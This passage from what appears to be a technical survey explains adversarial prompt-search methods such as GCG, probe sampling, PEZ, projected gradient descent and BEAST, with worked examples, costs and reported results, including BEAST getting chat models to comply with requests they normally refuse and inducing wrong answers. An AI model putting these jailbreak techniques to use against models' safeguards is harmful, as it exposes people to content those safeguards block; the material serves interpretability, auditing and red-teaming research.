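If the gradient raised the share of useful candidates from 1% to 3%, the chance of success in a small step would rise from 27.5% to 62%. The gradient would help less if useful replacements were common enough to find by random draws. This fits the results of Su and colleagues on their easiest model, and it would explain why a search without gradients can match GCG's original settings while a better-tuned search with gradients beats both.

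The gradient can be approximate because the final choice is based on exact tests. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) predicts the gradient instead of computing it with a backward pass.

### Why the estimate goes wrong

As the "bridge" example showed, the estimate becomes less reliable over long steps, because the second-order term it leaves out grows with the square of the distance. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which searches for tokens that language models fail to process properly, therefore limits its search to tokens near the current one. This limit excludes distant tokens that might work much better.

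A second source of error remains even when every single replacement has an accurate estimate. Suppose a tokeniser splits "giraffe" into "gir" and "affe", and we're looking for text that activates a latent for giraffes. The current prompt has "morning" and "chair" in two neighbouring positions. The activations might be:

| First token | Second token | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "morning" | "chair" | 2.0 |
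| "gir" | "chair" | 1.0 |
| "morning" | "affe" | 1.5 |
| "gir" | "affe" | 10.0 |

Replacing "morning" with "gir" lowers the activation by 1.0, and replacing "chair" with "affe" lowers it by 0.5. Adding the two effects gives a predicted activation of 0.5 for "giraffe", but the true value is 10 because the two tokens raise the activation only when they appear together.

In the Taylor expansion, the difference comes partly from an interaction term. If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the changes to the two embeddings, the expansion of the loss contains

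$$\delta_1^\top H_{12}\, \delta_2,$$

where $H_{12}$ describes how the gradient at one position changes when the embedding at the other position moves. This term is zero whenever only one token changes, so neither the gradient estimate nor an exact test of a single replacement can reveal it.

Testing pairs directly takes too much computation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, these two positions alone have about a billion combinations, and GCG would need two million iterations to test them all at 512 per iteration. A password of several tokens is even harder to find, because if a model responds only to the complete password, its output may be no different when half of the password is correct.

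### Local minima and early commitment

If no single replacement anywhere in the prompt improves on "morning chair", the prompt is a local minimum of the loss. GCG may still escape, because it can move to a worse prompt. If it moves to "morning affe", replacing "morning" with "gir" becomes a large improvement. But "gir" still has to make the gradient-based shortlist. Even if it does, GCG with its original settings has just under a 10% chance of testing it in a given iteration, and may put "chair" back first.

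It's hard to tell whether a search has reached a true local minimum, because confirming one for a 20-token prompt would mean testing all 639,980 single replacements, as many tests as GCG makes in 1,250 iterations. A search can also stall because the useful tokens aren't on its shortlists. Su and colleagues illustrate this with a search that changes a two-token text one position at a time and rejects anything worse. If no shortlisted token helps at either position, the text doesn't change, so neither do the gradient and the shortlists. The search then repeats the same tests indefinitely, even though a token just below the cutoff might have helped.

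Greedy selection can also discard useful candidates before the search stalls. Suppose one candidate lowers the loss by 0.5 but allows no further reduction, while another lowers it by 0.3 and makes a further reduction of 2.0 possible at the next step. GCG keeps the first and discards the second. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of GCG-style searches, which evaluate many candidates at each step but continue from very few.

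Some properties of SAE latents make this worse. Cardoso and colleagues note that a latent may respond to only one token in the vocabulary, so the search gets little guidance until it happens to try that token. Latents also point in overlapping directions, so text about something else can activate the target weakly. A search that starts improving such text may settle on the wrong pattern.

*Claudini* offers evidence that searches fall well short of what is possible. In its random-token task, a solution should exist because the prompt can ask the model to repeat the target. The best of 25 earlier methods reached a loss of 1.41 after automatic tuning. AI agents wrote new methods, mainly by combining parts of old ones, that reached about a tenth of that loss. The few new ideas were mostly ways to free a stuck search, such as disturbing the prompt after a period without progress.

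Adding randomness does not reliably keep the search from getting stuck. Zhao and colleagues used a small model to discard unpromising candidates before the exact tests, and the success rate for exact strings on Llama 2 rose from 57% to 69%. They suggest that the errors this filtering introduces may help a greedy search, as noise does in neural network training. But when they added simulated annealing to ordinary GCG, so that it sometimes accepted worse solutions to escape local minima, the success rate was 55%.

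### How much the starting point matters

If searches often get stuck, their results should depend on the starting prompt and on the random draw of candidates. Cardoso and colleagues tested both on 50 latents from the last three layers they studied, chosen to include more of the difficult ones. They ran GCG three times from a prompt written by the model and three times from a prompt of random tokens.

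Runs from the same starting prompt often reached very different final activations. The median gap between the highest and lowest was 0.20 of the latent's maximum in the dataset, which would be a gap of 10 for a latent with a maximum of 50. These runs differed only in their random draws, so a single run can seriously underestimate how strongly text can activate a latent.

Some of this spread may come from stopping the runs early. Each run tested 32 candidates in each of 50 iterations, or 1,600 in total, compared with 256,000 in the original GCG experiments. Each iteration tested only about 0.6% of the 5,120 available replacements (512 shortlisted tokens at each of ten positions).

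The effect of the starting prompt was less clear. The model-written prompt gave the better result in 62% of configurations. If each latent counts as one configuration, that is 31 out of 50, and if the two prompts were equally good, the model-written one would do at least this well about 6% of the time. The comparison also used only one prompt of each kind, and the researchers chose these two because their average results were the best and worst among six starting prompts in an earlier test. The comparison supports trying several starting prompts, but it doesn't establish that model-written text is generally a better starting point.

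### What a success proves and what a failure doesn't

When a search finds a prompt with the desired effect, anyone with the model can confirm it with one forward pass. It doesn't matter how inaccurate the gradient was or how lucky the draws were. If $\hat{x}$ is the best prompt found and $f$ is the feature,

$$\max_x f(x) \ge f(\hat{x}).$$

The search gives only a lower bound on the maximum. A full run of the original GCG tests at most 256,000 of the roughly $10^{90}$ possible 20-token prompts, so a failed run doesn't prove that no suitable prompt exists.

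Cardoso and colleagues compared GCG with BEAST, a beam search that doesn't use gradients. On some latents only GCG found strongly activating text, and on others only BEAST did. Both methods searched for ten-token prompts in the same model, so whenever only one succeeded, the other had missed a prompt that was within its search space. A strongly activating dataset example can also show that a search failed, although it may be longer than the prompts the search can build.

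Optimising continuous vectors is a less conclusive check. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* used a GCG-style search for 20 tokens that would push a model's activations towards a target associated with German output, but the search often fell short. Replacing the tokens with 20 freely adjustable vectors raised the success rate over 30 prompts to 97% on Gemma-2-2B and 93% on Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers conclude that the discrete search is a limitation. That is plausible, but the vectors don't correspond to text, so the experiment doesn't show whether suitable tokens existed for a better search to find.

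A failed search still carries some information if researchers know how often the method succeeds when there is something to find. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a probability $p$ that a model has a hidden trigger, and the search finds such triggers with probability $s$. After a failed search, the probability that the model has one is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}.$$

If $p$ is 50% and $s$ is 30%, a failed search lowers the probability that a trigger exists only to 41%. If $s$ were 95%, the probability would fall to about 5%. Estimating $s$ requires tests on models with known triggers, and the estimate applies only to similar triggers. Repeating the search helps less than the formula would suggest if it fails on the same targets every time. In that case, a different method may be more informative than another run.

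## Gradient-based variants that cut the cost or change the step

GCG uses almost all of its computation on exact tests, and it still often gets stuck. According to *Claudini*, it has more than 30 variants. Most change one part of the iteration: how the search tests candidates, obtains the gradient, or builds the next prompt. A separate family of methods optimises continuous vectors and converts them to tokens. Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that papers on new variants use different models and settings, and often change the loss too, so it is unclear how much the optimiser itself has improved.

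### Testing fewer candidates

Zhao and colleagues reduce the number of exact tests with a method called probe sampling. It uses a much smaller language model, the draft model, to discard unpromising candidates, and tests only the rest on the target model (the model the inputs are meant for). In their main experiments the draft model was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and the target models had about 7 billion.

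A draft model may rank candidates well for one prompt and badly for another, so the method measures the agreement between the two models at every iteration:

1. GCG generates its usual $B$ candidates.
2. The draft model computes the loss of all of them. Meanwhile, the target model computes the loss of $k$ candidates chosen at random, called the probe set.
3. The method ranks the probe set by each model's losses and converts the differences between the two rankings into an agreement score $\alpha$.
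4. It keeps the $(1-\alpha)B/R$ candidates with the lowest draft-model losses, where $R$ is a fixed number, and the target model tests those.
5. Of all the candidates that the target model has tested, including the probe set, the one with the lowest loss becomes the next prompt.

If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of candidate $i$, the agreement score is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{3\sum_{i=1}^{k} d_i^2}{k(k^2-1)}.$$

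Suppose the probe set has four candidates and the two models rank them identically except for swapping the top two. Two of the rank differences are then 1 and the others are 0, so $\alpha$ is $1 - 6/60 = 0.9$. When the score is high, the method relies more on the draft model and keeps fewer candidates. With $B = 512$ and $R = 8$, it would keep 6 candidates at a score of 0.9 and 35 at a score of 0.45, which was GPT-2's average. Including a probe set of 32 candidates, the total tested by the target model in an average iteration is at most 67 instead of 512.

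Probe sampling cut the time per iteration in searches for exact strings from 8.9 to 2.2 seconds on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 4.1 to 1.7 seconds on Vicuna-7B. The paper's headline speed-up of 5.6 times comes from a different task and combines probe sampling with simulated annealing. Probe sampling alone made that task 3.5 times as fast.

It is less clear how much the draft model's ranking contributes. The formula gives 1 for identical rankings, 0 for reversed ones and about 0.5 for unrelated ones, so GPT-2's average of 0.45 would be no better than random. But the paper also calls the score Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0 for unrelated rankings, and on that scale 0.45 is moderate agreement. Comparing the seven draft models that Zhao and colleagues tried doesn't settle the question, because a lower score also makes the method test more candidates. The draft model with the lowest average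 agreement (0.35) gave the highest success rate, but with about 42 candidates tested, while the one with the highest agreement (0.61) gave the lowest success rate with about 25. Running ordinary GCG with 67 random candidates per iteration would show how much of the benefit comes from the draft model and how much from taking smaller steps.

Adjusting the number of candidates at each iteration seems to help a little. The adaptive score succeeded in 85 of 100 validation cases, while the best of four fixed scores succeeded in 81 and took slightly longer.

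Probe sampling can speed up any search that tests many candidates. Zhao and colleagues also applied it to AutoPrompt and to APE, which has a language model write possible instructions for a task and keeps those that work best.

| Task | Search | Seconds, original | Seconds, with probe sampling | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, with probe sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | AutoPrompt | 228.4 | 127.2 | 91.4% | 90.6% |
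| Logical relation between two sentences | AutoPrompt | 42.7 | 23.6 | 69.3% | 68.9% |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | APE | 431.8 | 192.3 | 21.3% | 22.4% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | APE | 187.3 | 102.5 | 48.2% | 47.3% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | APE | 265.2 | 88.7 | 40.8% | 39.9% |

Probe sampling made the searches 1.8 to 3.0 times as fast and lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points. That loss is small compared with AutoPrompt's gains, but APE's gains are smaller. APE raised accuracy on the exam questions from 45.6% to 48.2%, and probe sampling removed about a third of that improvement.

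### Predicting the gradient

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* leaves the exact tests alone and removes the backward pass. GCG already runs a forward pass on the current prompt, which produces a hidden state $h$ (the model's activations) at every layer. The method takes the hidden state at layer 18 and predicts the gradient with a linear map:

$$\hat{g} = A h + b.$$

The search then makes its shortlists from $\hat{g}$ in the usual way and chooses among the candidates by their exact losses.

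To fit $A$ and $b$, the researchers ran ordinary GCG for 25 steps on 80 prompts and saved all 26 versions of each prompt. They made seven copies of every saved version, each with one token changed at random, which gave 16,640 examples with known gradients in total. They scaled the gradient at each position to length one before fitting the map. This scaling doesn't change how GCG ranks tokens, because GCG ranks them separately at each position.

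The argument for a linear map comes from an idealised, infinitely wide network, in which hidden states and gradients jointly follow a Gaussian distribution. The best possible prediction of the gradient is then linear in $h$, with

$$A = \mathrm{Cov}(g, h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, h)^{-1}.$$

Real transformers have finite width, so a nonlinear predictor might do better, but this choice of $A$ is still the best among linear ones.

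On three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the search handled about 1.5 to 3 times as many prompts per second. Success rates after 25 iterations were similar. On Qwen2.5-3B, for instance, they were 49.4% with the true gradient and 50.9% with the predicted one. Success rates are a coarser measure than the loss, so they could hide small differences in search quality.

The predictions are probably good enough for GCG because it uses exact tests. A bad prediction only puts some useless tokens on the shortlists. When predicted gradients were used to adjust embeddings directly, with no test to catch a bad step, the success rate after ten steps on Qwen2.5-3B was 19%, compared with 72% for true gradients. Because exact tests can make up for bad predictions, matching GCG's success rate doesn't show that the predictions are accurate. The paper's random baseline inserts random tokens without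 testing alternatives, so it can't separate the value of the predictions from the value of the exact tests.

The speed-up is surprisingly large. When each iteration tests 512 candidates, the backward pass accounts for less than 1% of the computation, so removing it should save almost no time, yet running 1.5 to 3 times as fast saves between a third and two thirds. The measured iterations were also much shorter than in earlier work. On Llama-2-7B, 25 of them took roughly ten seconds, or 0.4 seconds each, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured 8.9 seconds for one iteration of GCG on the chat version of that model with the same kind of processor. The new experiments may have used much smaller batches or much shorter texts, and a search at GCG's original settings would probably gain far less.

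Fitting the predictor also takes computation, because each of the 16,640 examples needs a true gradient. Each new search avoids 25 backward passes, so the method reduces total computation only after about 670 searches, and the main test set had only 320 prompts. The researchers note that a predictor may need refitting for a different model, layer, loss or distribution of prompts. The method is therefore better suited to repeating one kind of search thousands of times than to studying many SAE latents, since each latent defines a new loss.

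### Changing how the next prompt is built

Several variants use roughly as much compute as GCG and try to make better use of each iteration. Some change how candidate tokens are ranked. In the earlier worked example, the ranking put "bridge" first because it favors long steps. *TAO-Attack* counters this preference by considering a step's direction first and its size separately. The cosine similarity between a step and the downhill direction is 1 when they point exactly the same way. In the example, it is 1.00 for "cloud", 0.99 for "apple" and 0.98 for "bridge", so ranking by direction would move "bridge" from first to last among the three. But it would also put "cloud" above "apple", which has the lowest exact loss, so step size still matters once badly aligned tokens have been removed.

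Faster-GCG, as summarised in *Mask-GCG* (2025), instead adds a term for the distance between the old and new tokens. In the worked example, adding the squared distance to each predicted change would give the true change exactly, because that loss has the same curvature in every direction. The curvature of a transformer's loss varies with direction and prompt, so a distance term can only correct the typical error. Faster-GCG also replaces random sampling from the shortlists with greedy sampling, which prioritises the highest-ranked tokens. *Mask-GCG* learns which positions have little effect and removes them, so the search has fewer tokens to optimise.

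Momentum is meant to make the gradient less erratic. The gradient can change sharply when a single token changes, and a token that looks promising in one iteration may look harmful in the next. A search with momentum ranks tokens by a running average of the gradients,

$$m_t = \mu\, m_{t-1} + (1-\mu)\, g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the one-hot gradient at iteration $t$ and $\mu$ controls how slowly old gradients fade. Suppose the slope for "rain" over three iterations is −3, +3 and −3, while the slope for "river" is −2 every time. GCG would rank "rain" first in the third iteration. With $\mu = 0.5$ and the average starting at the first gradient, "rain" has an average slope of −1.5 and "river" has −2, so "river" comes first.

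The drawback is that the old gradients were computed on earlier prompts. In the "giraffe" example, "affe" becomes an excellent replacement once "gir" precedes it. An average that includes gradients from before that change would keep "affe" off the shortlist for longer. Momentum should therefore help most when the gradient fluctuates for reasons unrelated to token quality, and least when tokens depend strongly on each other.

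Replacing one token at a time is slow, so a search can test the usual candidates and then combine the best ones. If the five best candidates change five different positions, the search can build prompts with the best two changes, the best three, and so on, and test them all with four more forward passes. These tests are needed because changes that help separately can work less well together. If a prompt needs one word that suggests France, inserting either "Paris" or "Lyon" may help, but inserting both wastes a position.

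Combining good replacements in this way speeds up progress that GCG could have made one token at a time. It wouldn't find "giraffe" in the earlier example, because neither half of the word helps when inserted alone. The search has to sample both tokens at once, and two positions with shortlists of 256 tokens give 65,536 possible pairs. *Mask-GCG* describes I-GCG, which updates several positions at once and also varies the target text. This changes both the optimiser and the loss, so an improvement over GCG can't be credited to multi-token steps alone.

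To avoid losing progress, the search can store the best few prompts found so far in a buffer and build its next candidates from one of them, instead of always moving to the best new candidate. If prompts stay in the buffer after use and the search always picks the best one, it returns to the same prompt until it finds an improvement. This prevents losses but makes the search more likely to stay in a local minimum, and it never uses the other prompts in the buffer. If the search removes each prompt after using it, it moves on to the second best when the best one leads to no improvement. This can get it out of a local minimum, but it uses some iterations on worse prompts.

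*Claudini* gives indirect evidence that these changes help when combined. An AI agent with access to 33 earlier methods and their results designed new optimisers that reached a loss of 0.12 on the random-token targets used for development. An agent that started with only GCG reached 2.12, even though it found probe sampling online. In a separate experiment on one model, the best design from one run combined momentum with the ranking from *TAO-Attack*, and the best from another combined multi-token replacement with repeated disturbances of the prompt. The agents changed many things at once, so these results don't show how much any single component contributes.

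### Continuous relaxations and the problem of rounding

Continuous methods let each position hold a blend of tokens during the search, so they can follow the gradient in small steps, as one would for an image, instead of choosing among replacement tokens. They then round the result to actual tokens, which can undo all the progress made during the search.

For example, the embeddings in the earlier toy vocabulary were (1, 0) for "tea", (0, 2) for "rain" and (3, 1) for "chair". Suppose the loss is the squared distance from the embedding to (0.5, 1). A blend of half "tea" and half "rain" lies exactly on that point and has a loss of 0. Rounding to either "tea" or "rain" gives a loss of 1.25, and rounding to "chair" gives 6.25. Running the continuous search for longer wouldn't help, because the blend already has the lowest possible loss and no token is close to it.

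GBDA, a method from 2021, tries to keep blends close to real tokens by optimising a probability distribution over the vocabulary at each position. It gives every token $v$ an adjustable score $\theta_v$ and draws a blend with weights

$$\pi_v = \frac{\exp((\theta_v + \gamma_v)/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp((\theta_u + \gamma_u)/\tau)},$$

where each $\gamma_v$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution and $\tau$ is a temperature. Choosing the token with the largest $\theta_v + \gamma_v$ would be equivalent to sampling from the softmax of the scores. The formula, called the Gumbel-softmax, is a smooth version of that choice, so gradients can pass through it to the scores.

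High and low temperatures both cause problems. If two tokens' noisy scores differ by 1, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the blend is far from any single token. At a temperature of 0.1, the weights are 0.99995 and 0.00005. Rounding then changes almost nothing, but small changes to the scores also have almost no effect on the blend, so the gradient gives little guidance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that very large models magnify the difference between a blend and a real token, which would help explain why methods like this had limited success on chat models.

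PEZ deals with rounding during the search. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, note that rounding a finished continuous prompt to the nearest tokens badly damages its performance. Rounding after every step can instead leave the prompt stuck. For example, if two tokens are at 0 and 1 on a line and the gradient moves the prompt 0.2 to the right at each step, a prompt that starts at 0 is rounded back to 0 every time and never reaches 1.

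PEZ therefore keeps a continuous version of the prompt and a copy rounded to the nearest tokens. It computes the gradient at the rounded copy but applies the step to the continuous version. In the example, the continuous version moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where the nearest token changes from 0 to 1. The idea comes from training neural networks whose weights can take only a few values, where rounding after every update would also erase small changes. Because PEZ measures every gradient at real tokens, it never optimises for a blend that the model would not receive in use.

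Wen and colleagues tested PEZ by searching for prompts that help GPT-2 Large classify film reviews. Accuracy was 80.8% with a fixed template alone, 88.1% with a PEZ prompt and 93.4% with an unrestricted continuous prompt, so PEZ achieved a little more than half of the continuous prompt's improvement. Rounding after every step reached 87.6%, so keeping a continuous version made little difference on this model. That baseline is a simplified form of AutoPrompt without the exact tests, so the comparison doesn't show how PEZ would do against a search that has them. Because a PEZ prompt is made of real tokens, it can also be used on a model with different embeddings, which a continuous prompt can't. A PEZ prompt found on GPT-2 Large raised accuracy on OPT-6.7B, a larger model, from 58.7% to 72.4%.

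PEZ failed completely when Zou and colleagues used it to make chat models produce exact strings, but it did well on a task with a different loss. In *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) ran PEZ, GCG and random search for 3,000 steps each to find text whose representation in CLIP, a model that compares text with images, matched that of a given picture. GCG reached a slightly better loss than PEZ, but the PEZ prompts generated images closer to the originals. GCG and random search made most of their progress within about 25 steps and performed so similarly that the gradient seemed to add little.

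Comparing the methods at equal numbers of steps also favoured GCG. PEZ needs one forward and one backward pass per step, while GCG also tests 512 candidates, so GCG used roughly 170 times as much computation. Williams and colleagues do not settle why the ranking of the two methods reverses between tasks. One possible reason is that CLIP's score rewards a word that is approximately right, while producing an exact string requires every target token to become likely in turn. The loss was also a weak guide to how closely the generated images matched the originals. A captioning model that performed no search had a worse loss than every optimiser, yet its captions produced images about as close to the originals as PEZ's prompts did.

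*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) returns to blends but limits how far they can be from real tokens. It relaxes the one-hot vector at each position to allow any nonnegative weights that add up to one. Each iteration takes a gradient step and then makes two corrections, called projections. The simplex projection makes the weights valid again. The entropy projection keeps them from being spread too evenly. If they are too close to the point where all tokens have equal weight, it pushes them away until they reach a required distance. With three tokens and a required distance of 0.6, weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) would become about (0.78, 0.22, 0) after one round of both corrections. The required distance starts small and gradually increases, so the search can explore blends early but has to move toward single tokens later.

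During the search, the method also evaluates the rounded prompt, formed by taking the token with the largest weight at each position, and saves the best one found. If the search goes too long without improving on that prompt, it restarts from it. A blend that scores well but rounds to a poor prompt can therefore waste some steps without determining the final result. A second relaxation lets the search insert or remove tokens smoothly, so the length of the prompt can change. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), which uses the same optimiser, limits the size of the gradient at each token so that one extreme value can't distort the running averages that determine later steps. It also converts the rounded prompt to text and back to detect token sequences that the tokeniser would not reproduce.

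A step of projected gradient descent also takes little computation, about as much as four forward passes, including a check of the rounded prompt. The method can therefore make well over 100 steps with the computation that one iteration of GCG uses at the original settings.

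## BEAST: building the text by beam search without gradients

GCG and the variants described so far start with a complete prompt and revise it. BEAST (Beam Search-based Adversarial Attack) builds the text from left to right, one token at a time. It uses only forward passes, choosing which tokens to try based on the model's next-token probabilities rather than a gradient. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha et al., 2024) introduced it as a quicker way to attack chat models.

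### The algorithm

The search starts from a fixed text, such as a user's question, and adds tokens after it. It first draws $k_1$ different tokens from the model's distribution for the next token, which gives $k_1$ partial texts. The list of partial texts that the search keeps is called the beam. The search extends each of them with $k_2$ different tokens, drawn in the same way, and runs a forward pass on each of the $k_1 \times k_2$ candidates to get its exact loss. The $k_1$ candidates with the lowest loss become the new beam, and the process repeats until the added text has $n$ tokens.

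In pseudocode, with $s$ as the fixed text and $e$ as anything that must follow the added tokens, such as a marker that ends the user's message:

```
input: texts s and e, loss L, numbers k1, k2 and n

beam = k1 different tokens from the model's distribution after s
best = nothing, with infinite loss

repeat n - 1 times:
    candidates = empty list
    for each text b in the beam:
        draw k2 different tokens from the distribution after s + b
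        add b + token to candidates for each of them
    compute the exact loss L(s + c + e) of every candidate c
    beam = the k1 candidates with the lowest losses
    if the best candidate has a lower loss than best:
        best = that candidate

return best
```

The search doesn't score the first tokens by themselves, so it keeps all of them until the second step. It also records the best candidate found at any length of two or more tokens, because adding a token can make the loss worse.

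Sadasivan and colleagues minimise the perplexity of a target text to make a model produce it. For a fixed target, perplexity ranks candidates in the same order as Zou and colleagues' loss.

Suppose the fixed text is "On her way out, Mia", the target is "umbrella", and the search can add three tokens with $k_1 = k_2 = 2$. Treat every word as one token. The two first tokens that the search draws are "took" and "saw", and the next two steps might go as follows:

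| Step | Added text | Probability of "umbrella" next | Perplexity of the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "took her" | 0.05 | 20 | kept |
| 2 | "took the" | 0.02 | 50 | kept |
| 2 | "saw rain" | 0.001 | 1,000 | dropped |
| 2 | "saw the" | 0.0005 | 2,000 | dropped |
| 3 | "took the folding" | 0.2 | 5 | returned |
| 3 | "took her red" | 0.04 | 25 | |
| 3 | "took her coat" | 0.0001 | 10,000 | |
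| 3 | "took the bus" | 0.0001 | 10,000 | |

The best result comes from "took the", which ranked second after step 2. If the search had kept only the top-ranked text, it would have returned "took her", since neither of that text's extensions improves on it. The beam is still too narrow to keep "saw rain". If longer texts were allowed, "saw rain and took her" might have made "umbrella" very likely, but the search cannot return to "saw rain" after step 2.

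### Counting the evaluations

BEAST scores $k_1 k_2 (n-1)$ candidates, which is 8 in the example. Sadasivan and colleagues usually set $k_1$ and $k_2$ to the same value, $k$. With their main settings of $k = 15$ and $n = 40$, a full run scores 225 × 39 = 8,775 candidates. A GCG run at its original settings tests 256,000, about 29 times as many, to optimise only 20 tokens. When BEAST also adds 20 tokens, it scores 4,275 candidates, and GCG tests about 60 times as many.

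Drawing the tokens takes another 586 forward passes in the 40-token run if the program does it separately from scoring. Most of these are unnecessary because, as Cardoso and colleagues point out, one forward pass can both score a candidate and supply the probabilities for its next token. This works even when the target follows the candidate in the same pass, since later tokens don't affect earlier ones.

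Appending can also make each evaluation faster. A BEAST program can store the computation for each text in the beam, then process only the new token and whatever follows it. GCG programs similarly store the computation for the text before the editable tokens, but GCG may replace a token near the beginning of the editable ones, which changes the computation for everything after it.

However, BEAST stops once the text reaches its full length, while GCG can keep improving the same 20 tokens for as long as compute allows. In the benchmark by Ben-Tov and Sharif, the compute budget was roughly equal to one original GCG run, and BEAST used less than a tenth of it. BEAST reached a low loss quickly and then levelled off, so it ranked better at small budgets than at large ones.

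They kept the original beam settings, so the benchmark doesn't show what a wider beam could have done with the remaining computation. For 20 tokens, the passes in one GCG run would be enough for a $k$ of about 115. Cardoso and colleagues used a much wider beam to search for ten-token prompts, with $k_1 = 128$ and $k_2 = 32$, which gives 4,096 candidates per step. That is eight times as many as GCG tests in an iteration at its original settings, so BEAST doesn't always use less computation than GCG.

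### What the search gains and loses without a gradient

A backward pass uses intermediate results from every layer of the forward pass, so a search without one needs less memory. Sadasivan and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter models on a 48 GB graphics card, but they report that a 24 GB card is enough if the search is allowed slightly more than a minute.

The loss also doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can be any number that a program can compute for a text, such as another language model's rating of the reply. GCG needs a fixed target, but BEAST can generate a reply to each candidate and score the reply. Generating replies takes extra forward passes, and the random choice of tokens makes the scores noisy.

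BEAST still needs the model's full next-token probabilities, which a chat service that returns only text doesn't provide. AdvDecoding, a related method in Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark, avoids this by drawing tokens from a second language model, so the target model only has to supply what the loss requires.

One drawback of BEAST is that it builds the text in order and never revises a token. If the third token turns out to be a bad choice at step 20, the search can only switch to another text in the beam with a different third token. After many steps there may be no such text, because the texts in a beam often descend from the same early candidate. In the example, both texts kept after step 2 began with "took". GCG can replace any token at any time, so it can correct an early choice once the rest of the prompt has changed.

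The other drawback is that BEAST rarely tries tokens to which the model assigns a low probability. Suppose a token would be ideal for the loss but has a probability of one in a million at every position. With $k = 15$ and 40 tokens, 8,775 independent draws would have less than a 1% chance of including it. GCG could put the same token on a shortlist in its first iteration, because its gradient estimate does not depend on how likely a token is.

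But the model's predictions can be a better guide than the gradient when a word consists of several tokens. In the earlier "giraffe" example, "gir" and "affe" helped only together. Once BEAST has "gir" in its beam, the model is likely to give "affe" a high probability, so the search will probably try it at the next step. "gir" only has to stay in the beam until then, and it always does if it is one of the unscored first tokens.

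### Readability and the size of the beam

If BEAST drew one token at each step and never compared losses, its text would have a cross-entropy typical of text the model generates. Choosing candidates by their loss makes the text less typical, but every candidate still comes from the model's predictions, so BEAST doesn't need a separate penalty for unnatural text.

The protection weakens as $k_2$ grows, because the search has to draw $k_2$ different tokens. If the model gives "affe" a probability of 0.99 after "gir", and $k_2$ is 15, at least 14 of the 15 extensions must come from the remaining 1%. The search will choose one of these unlikely continuations whenever its loss is low enough. A larger $k_1$ affects readability less directly. It preserves more alternative beginnings, but it also gives the search more candidates to select from by their loss.

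Sadasivan and colleagues measured the trade-off on Vicuna-7B by setting $k_1$ and $k_2$ to the same value, $k$, and varying it. With $k = 3$, a search took 10 seconds and succeeded for 66% of requests. With $k = 15$, it took 2.65 minutes and succeeded for 98%, but the text was less readable. When they added a filter that rejected any prompt with a higher perplexity than all the original requests, $k = 7$ gave the best results. Because they always changed $k_1$ and $k_2$ together, these results don't show how much each contributes.

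The texts BEAST produces are only relatively readable. Many of the published ones consist of disjointed phrases with misspellings and stray punctuation. A low perplexity for each token, given the words before it, doesn't ensure that the whole text makes sense.

When one text has to work with several prompts, the search draws tokens from a single combined distribution. Sadasivan and colleagues add up the model's next-token logits across all the prompts and apply the softmax to the total, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them. If "perhaps" has a probability of 0.5 after one prompt and 0.01 after another, while "today" has 0.1 after both, the products are 0.005 and 0.01, so the search is twice as likely to draw "today". The method therefore favours tokens that are reasonably likely after every prompt. It then chooses among the candidates by their total loss,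 as GCG does.

### The 2024 results

The minute in the paper's title is the time allowed for each prompt on a single Nvidia RTX A6000 workstation graphics card. At $k = 15$, that is enough for only about 15 of the 40 tokens, if each step takes equally long. In that minute, BEAST made Vicuna-7B comply with most of 100 requests that it would normally refuse, about twice as many as the best competing method, but Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with fewer than one in ten.

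These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from small models from 2023. Three of the seven models complied with over 90% of the requests before the search added anything, so we can learn little about the search from high success rates on those models. The gradient-based method that needed more than an hour per prompt was a relative of GCG that also optimises for readable text, so the experiment supports the claim that BEAST was fast but doesn't measure its advantage over GCG.

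Sadasivan and colleagues also used BEAST to induce wrong answers. They added text to questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer incorrectly, and searched for additions that gave the model's own reply a high perplexity. BEAST can use this loss, which depends on a newly generated reply, because it doesn't need a gradient. Human raters found that the share of wrong answers from Vicuna-7B rose from 37% to 52%. The comparison was with the plain questions rather than with questions followed by equally long unoptimised text, so some of the increase may come from the confusion that any irrelevant addition would cause.

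The third application was testing whether a text was in a model's training data. Existing tests flag texts that the model predicts unusually well. Sadasivan and colleagues expected that training texts would also be easier to extend in a predictable way, so they used BEAST to add tokens that lowered the perplexity of the whole text. With perplexity as the loss, BEAST is the same as the beam search long used to generate text from language models.

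They measured the tests by AUROC, the probability that a test ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data, so guessing scores 50%. Adding the search to one existing test raised its average score over seven models from 56.4% to 59.1%, but on Llama-2-7B the score fell by more than 11 points. They used only 100 texts, so if half came from the training data, the standard error of each model's score is around 6 points. An average improvement this small needs confirmation on a larger set of texts.

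### Where to add the tokens

Appending tokens works well when the target comes after the prompt. In the "umbrella" example, each added token stays in the context from which the model predicts the target. Later tokens can strengthen the effect of earlier ones, so the search can make steady progress.

It is less suitable for a feature that the search reads at the last token, as Cardoso and colleagues found with SAE latents. Each new token becomes the one at which the search measures the activation, so the previous measurement no longer applies. Suppose a latent responds to the word "bank", and responds more strongly when the text is about rivers:

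| Text | Activation at the last token |
|---|---|
| "bank" | 4 |
| "bank of" | 0 |
| "bank bank" | 4 |
| "river" | 0 |
| "river bank" | 7 |
| "muddy river bank" | 9 |

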